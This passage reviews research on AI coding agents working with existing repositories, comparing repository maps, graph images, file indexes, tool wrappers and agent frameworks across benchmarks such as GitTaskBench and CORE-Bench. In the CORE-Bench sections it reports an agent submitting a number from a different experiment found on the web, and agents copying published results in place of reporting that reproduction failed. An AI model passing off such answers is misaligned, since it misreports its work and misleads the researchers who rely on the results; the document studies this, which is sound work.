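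The comments had a clearer effect on consistency. Over ten runs of the same 50 tasks, the variation in accuracy between runs fell by roughly half. On 80 bug reports where the two versions named different functions, a repair agent fixed 48 with the list from the annotated code and 38 with the other list. Over the full set of 500 reports, this is a difference of about two percentage points.

Sepidband and colleagues found that maps save tokens more reliably than they improve results. When Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 only had to list the ten most likely locations of a fault in Linux, the right file was on the list in 71.7% of cases without a map and in 75.7% to 82.9% with one. The best map combined calls, imports, documentation and the code's structure. All five maps in the study reduced token use by 25% to 39%.

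When the agent also had to fix the problem, on SWE-bench Pro, maps still cut token use by 17% to 26%. But they did not consistently raise the success rate, which was 49.0% without a map and between 44.3% and 50.6% with one. In a third task, writing a test that reproduces a bug, every map increased token use. The agents with maps were also instructed to use them, so these results reflect the instructions as well as the maps.

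### Showing the graph as an image

A graph written out as text takes up many tokens and loses its layout. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeRepo, a tool that draws the graph as a picture instead. The picture shows the files and functions around whichever one the agent asks about, with arrows for imports, calls and other links. Ma, Chen and colleagues tested the tool on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified.

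Graph images alone worked badly because a model needs the exact names and syntax to edit code. When the agents' usual commands returned images instead of text, success rates fell by 13.6 to 34.1 percentage points, and costs rose because the agents kept asking for more images.

Adding the images to the usual text worked better. Across four models, success rates changed by −2.2 to +1.8 points, while costs fell by 3% to 46%. In one example, the task was to add a feature to the astronomy library Astropy, which required finding the existing files to copy. An agent using ordinary search took eight steps to find them, while one using SeeRepo took two because a picture of the right folder showed the naming pattern. Both agents fixed the problem.

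When the agent used the images mattered more than their style. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate was 55.0% without images and 55.4% when the agent used them to find the fault, but it fell to 50.0% when the agent used them just before editing the code. Ma and colleagues suggest that by then the agent has already found the right place, and the images distract it with related code that doesn't need to change. All these tests used Python projects. Images also don't help with a missing package or driver.

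### An index of every file

The maps above show how pieces of code connect, but not why developers wrote them that way. *AOCI* (Liu, Zuo et al., 2026) proposes an index that records both. A language model writes one entry for each file or database table, and another model reads the whole index before starting a task. When a file changes, only its entry needs updating.

One example entry describes `auth.go`, the file that checks whether a user has logged in. A five-character tag gives the file's layer in the system, subject area, importance, technical features and size. The rest of the entry describes what the file does, related files, the functions it offers to other code, and design decisions such as accepting an API key when the normal login method fails.

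Liu and colleagues tested the index with 120 questions about four web projects. Three models each answered the questions with six different kinds of context:

| Context | Average score |
|---|---|
| Exactly the files needed for the answer | 90.06% |
| AOCI index | 65.00% |
| Up to 200,000 tokens of raw code | 37.95% |
| Summaries in ordinary prose | 35.63% |
| RepoMap, an outline of functions and classes from Aider | 34.90% |
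| Files found by keyword search | 34.42% |

With the index, models scored 97.67% on finding a file but 45.65% on listing everything connected to a feature, only about seven points higher than with raw code. On one project, they did better at this second task with raw code, because the questions required exact names that the index's summaries left out. The models had no tools in this test, so the keyword-search result reflects a single search, not the performance of an agent that can keep searching.

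In a test on one project, removing the design decisions from the index lowered the score by 20 points, and removing the lists of related files lowered it by about eight. Removing the tags made no difference. Much of the index's value therefore comes from information that a call graph doesn't contain.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues used the index for 19 real development tasks on five business systems. They found no defects in the resulting code, compared with 39 in the code from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode combined. All the tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each of the three agents updated only two of the four database queries that needed a new field. The index also used about a tenth as many tokens as each of the three agents.

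These results are less convincing than they look. Members of the research team did the tasks themselves, on systems they had built. With AOCI, they worked with the model in a web chat, so their own knowledge could have guided it. They also estimated its token use from text length. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for defects after reading the AOCI index, which could have biased it toward code based on that index. The team has also applied for patents on the method.

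The index addresses the size of a repository and its hidden links. It doesn't help with installation, since all five systems were already running. Someone also has to create the index first, which makes more sense for a project a company maintains for years than for a repository a user wants to try once.

### Installing once and reusing the result

Even with a map, each agent still has to install the repository and work out how to call it. Several systems do this work once and package the result so later agents only have to use it.

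EnvX turns a repository into an agent that accepts requests in ordinary language. It installs the repository, prepares data for checking each step, and writes a description of what the repository can do so that other agents can call on it. In one demonstration, three such agents together turned a written prompt into a picture in a particular style.

EnvX led OpenHands by only two tasks on GitTaskBench with Claude 3.7, but Chen and colleagues stress that it used far fewer tokens. As with RepoMaster, the saving depends on which agent it is compared with. EnvX used about 563,000 input tokens, slightly more than SWE-agent. Chen and colleagues discuss RepoMaster but leave it out of their results table. RepoMaster passed 34 tasks with the older Claude 3.5, compared with EnvX's 28, although the two teams may have scored their outputs differently.

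The main advantage of a packaged repository is that later agents can reuse it, but GitTaskBench doesn't test this. Two other systems focus on reuse through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call external tools. Each system installs a repository, selects useful functions, and writes a wrapper so that an agent can call them without reading the code. An agent using a well-made wrapper for FunASR, for example, couldn't mistakenly import a FunASR method as a free-standing function.

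In *Code2MCP*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried this on 50 scientific repositories, using a GPT-4o model from May 2024. A conversion counted as successful only if the wrapper started and at least three documented functions worked. Code2MCP converted 32 repositories, eight of them only after it used error messages to repair its first attempt. It couldn't build a working environment for 12 of the other 18.

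When Ouyang and colleagues classified the failures, installation problems and wrong guesses about how to call a function accounted for more than half of the labels. Some repositories also don't suit this approach. A collection of scripts or a point-and-click program may have no functions an agent could usefully call.

Di, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRosella*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, converted 122 scientific repositories:

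| Method | Repositories converted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in a single attempt | 10 (8.2%) |
| ToolRosella, first attempt | 41 (33.6%) |
| ToolRosella after three rounds of repair | 75 (61.5%) |
| Human engineers assisted by GPT-5.3-Codex | 110 (90.2%) |

ToolRosella took an average of 7.2 minutes per repository, while the engineers took 31.6. However, Di and colleagues say this comparison uses ToolRosella's first attempt, which converted only a third of the repositories. The repairs that raised the success rate to 61.5% would have added to ToolRosella's time.

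Installation was again the main obstacle. Of the 81 repositories that failed on the first attempt, 61 failed because of missing packages or other environment problems. After repair, 34 of the 81 succeeded. Di and colleagues found that the rest often failed because of things outside the repository, such as a download that no longer worked or settings the developers had never written down.

Agents succeeded much more often when they could call the wrapped tools. On a set of scientific tasks, RepoMaster succeeded 16.3% of the time when it worked directly with repositories and 81.5% of the time with the tools. Two other agents improved by 60 and 76.5 percentage points. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in turning a repository into something an agent can call.

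It doesn't show that agents can do that work by themselves, because the tools covered all 122 repositories, and human engineers had converted the ones that ToolRosella couldn't. Di and colleagues don't report how RepoMaster performs with only the 75 automatic conversions. A wrapper also offers only the functions that someone chose to include, so a user who needs the program to do something new may have to go back to the code.

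## Is the weakness in the model or in the framework?

Wang and colleagues blame frameworks for much of the trouble, because most don't show the model a repository's structure. If they are right, a better framework should help even when the model stays the same. The opposing view is that the models of early 2025 were too weak, and that a good enough model needs little more than a command line. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test of building repositories, comes close to this view, concluding that the model's own ability matters most and that improving it would help far more than changing the agent's strategy.

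### Reading GitTaskBench both ways

Ni and colleagues ran four models in all three of their frameworks, and Claude 3.7 in two. The third framework, Aider, is an open-source tool for pair programming. These are the pass rates, with the cost per completed task in brackets:

| Model | Aider | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.85% ($0.03) | 10.19% ($0.78) | 14.82% ($1.94) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.67% ($0.003) | 12.04% ($0.11) | 26.85% ($1.31) |
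| Claude 3.5 | 12.96% ($0.03) | 22.23% ($1.38) | 40.74% ($8.95) |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.41% ($0.04) | 31.48% ($0.66) | 42.59% ($0.94) |
| Claude 3.7 | – | 42.59% ($1.67) | 48.15% ($29.80) |

Within OpenHands, changing the model from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 raises the pass rate by 33 percentage points. With Claude 3.5, changing the framework from Aider to OpenHands raises it by 28 points. For the four models tested in all three frameworks, the average pass rate is 10% in Aider, 19% in SWE-agent and 31% in OpenHands. Their individual averages across the frameworks range from 9% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-4.1. With only 54 tasks, these ranges are too similar to show which factor matters more.

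The effect of each factor also depends on the other, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V3 is the best of the four models in Aider but third in the other two frameworks. Claude 3.5 gained ten tasks when moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands, while Claude 3.7 gained only three. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the table, also gained only two or three, so Claude 3.7's smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that better models need less help.

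The frameworks also differ in several ways at once. Aider used fewer than 15,000 input tokens per completed task with every model, so it can hardly have explored the repositories much. Ni and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per step in OpenHands but 150 seconds per command in SWE-agent, which matters when an agent has to download large packages. When they doubled the limit in OpenHands, GPT-4o closed 20 points of its 33-point gap with Claude 3.7, though Claude 3.7 might also have improved with more time.

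The costs somewhat support the view that better models can manage with simpler frameworks. Claude 3.5 needed OpenHands to pass 22 tasks, at $8.95 per completed task. Claude 3.7 passed 23 in SWE-agent at less than a fifth of that cost per task.

RepoMaster's 34 passes with Claude 3.5 are the best evidence that the weakness is in the framework. With GPT-4o, however, RepoMaster kept part of its lead over OpenHands even without its map and selective reading, so those two features don't explain the whole lead.

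### Evidence from building and fixing software

Some newer comparisons of models and frameworks test agents on building a repository, which is a different task from using one. *NL2Repo-Bench* gives the agent an empty folder and a description of a Python library, and asks it to write the whole library. The score is the average share of the original project's tests that the new library passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.2% in Claude Code, 39.9% in OpenHands and 39.2% in Cursor, a commercial framework.

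This is the main evidence for the benchmark's conclusion about models, but it covers only one model. Other models' results depended more on the framework. Gemini 3 Pro got stuck in a loop so often in OpenHands that the benchmark's developers ran it in Cursor instead. GPT-5 scored 21.7% in OpenHands, where it didn't declare the job finished in 84.5% of tasks, often because it had stopped to wait for user input when no user was present. A framework that prompted it to continue might have raised its score.

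Even for Sonnet 4.5, results in the two frameworks differ more on some types of project than they do in total. On web development projects, it scored 56.9% in Claude Code and 37.3% in OpenHands, but it did better in OpenHands on system tools. There are only ten web projects, so chance may explain some of this.

Zero2Repo, from October 2026, is the same kind of test with much stronger models. Yang and colleagues ran four of the models in two frameworks each. One of the frameworks was always OpenCode, an open-source program that works with models from many companies:

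| Model | Developer's own framework | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 17 | 6 of 17 |

Changing the framework moved a model's score by up to three tasks. Changing the model mattered more, since the 13 models that ran in OpenCode solved between one and 14 tasks. But the order of the top two models depends on the framework. Opus 5.5 scores higher if both use OpenCode, and GPT-6 Astra scores higher if each uses its developer's own framework.

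A gap of three tasks can come from very small mistakes, because one failed test is enough to fail a task. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 98% of the tests in each of the five tasks it failed in OpenCode. Each configuration also had just one scored run per task, so Yang and colleagues warn that the gaps include ordinary variation between runs.

A developer's own framework isn't always the best one for its models. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents modernize existing repositories, Opus 4.5 passed more tests in Claude Code (48.2%) than in OpenCode (42.0%), but GPT-5.2 passed more in OpenCode (43.0%) than in Codex (30.4%).

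Newer models seem to lose less performance when they work with simple tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares bug fixing in Codex and in Terminus 2, which gives the model only a plain command line. GPT-5's score was 25% higher in Codex, but GPT-5.4's was 4% higher. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has similarly small gaps for other 2026 models. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2.

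### Running published research code

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce papers' results from their published code, directly measures how well they use existing repositories. Its hardest version has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. The agent receives the code, data and README, and must answer questions about the results. People had already confirmed that the code could run.

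The benchmark's developers normally run every model in their own framework, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, they reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. Their leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also lists a score of 33% in a general-purpose framework. Running the whole benchmark cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, before any discount for caching.

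The team wasn't sure why the gap was so large. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models but hinder strong ones. Opus 4.1, released only a few months before Opus 4.5, scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%).

Later results don't fit either explanation well. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer that the agent could read from an existing file. They fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39. They then ran three models in three frameworks each:

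| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own framework | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to eight, or three tasks, on the corrected tasks. Opus 4.6, a stronger model, did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved every task. GPT-5.4 solved barely half of the tasks in CORE-Agent but nearly all in Codex. The models' reasoning settings varied between frameworks, which may explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not GPT-5.4's 44-point gap.

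#### How the framework changes the outcome

Nadgir and colleagues found that agents passed 95.2% of runs in which they traced an error to its cause and fixed it, compared with 67.8% of runs in which they abandoned the paper's code and wrote their own. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches appeared, so it doesn't come only from agents rewriting the hardest repositories. Agents made direct fixes in 82% of runs in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent.

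A task involving a PyTorch program that classifies data shows how model and framework interact. Running in CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found that the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. It left them broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6, also running in CORE-Agent, found broken links too, but it recreated them, ran the program and passed.

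In Codex, GPT-5.4 got as far as running the program, which crashed because the path to its working folder was too long for the operating system. The model found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 made the same fix and calculated the correct result, but reached the 45-minute limit before submitting an answer. Comparing the two models on this task would give opposite results depending on the frameworks used.

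Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every one of the 39 tasks in at least one framework, so none of the tasks was beyond these models. Some failures may still have been due to chance rather than the framework, because taking the best of several attempts would raise a score even if the attempts differed only by chance.

### How much of the early-2025 failure remains

GitTaskBench has no scores for 2026 models, so CORE-Bench offers the best comparison over time. In the CORE-Agent framework, Claude 3.7 solved 16 of the original 45 tasks (36%) and GPT-4.1 solved 15 (33%). Errors in the benchmark caused some of their failures. But even if each of the 15 errors had made Claude 3.7 fail a different task, it would still have failed 14 others (31%). A year later, Opus 4.6 failed none of the corrected tasks in the same framework, and the best agents in Codex failed one.

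The result extends beyond the original subjects. Nadgir and colleagues also tried 12 configurations of Codex on 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and each configuration solved between 84% and 100% of them.

The reasons for failure have also changed. Environment setup caused 65% of the failures in GitTaskBench. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to classify 56 failures from their framework comparison, and it attributed only six to dependencies, all in OpenCode. Another 14 runs timed out while the agent tried one fix after another, and some of those were also stuck on installation. The most common failure, with 18 cases, was calculating or reporting the wrong quantity.

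The same team also tested agents on papers outside the benchmark. Five researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science, sometimes by hand and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. The 25 sessions by hand took about twice as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit, which no session with the agent did. The researchers said the agent helped with environment setup in every session.

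The conditions were fairly favourable. The machines came with support for Python and R, the researchers chose papers whose code would run in under 45 minutes, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards. The researchers were also co-authors of the study and had no independent way to check whether the reproduced results were right.

An agent can also do well on one set of repositories and much worse on a similar one. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in Codex, solved 97.4% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model and framework on 221 tasks from 54 papers, and the agent solved 62.1%. It got every task right for 35.8% of the papers, compared with 78.0% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

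Codex often failed because an R package was missing or because the code contained file paths from the original author's computer. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute these failures to Codex's limited ability to fix such problems. But the same model and framework had handled research code in CORE-Bench, so the difference may be partly due to the prompts, which weren't the same for the two agents, or to the restricted environment, which blocked web searches.

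Giving the agents the published paper reduced the share of papers for which Codex failed to produce an answer from 27.0% to 5.6%, but it also made false successes more likely. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognized this every time without the paper, but only 63.3% of the time with it. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it.

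The agents' confidence does not help identify bad results. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five models in Codex how sure they were, the models' average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the runs were correct. None of the models was clearly better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Agents still fail much more often when they have to prepare a bare machine or change the code. In DeployBench, the best model solved 51% of the tasks. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) tests engineering work inside real machine-learning repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 52.3% of the individual tests but completed only 16.5% of the tasks, because a task counts only if every test passes. Neither result includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.
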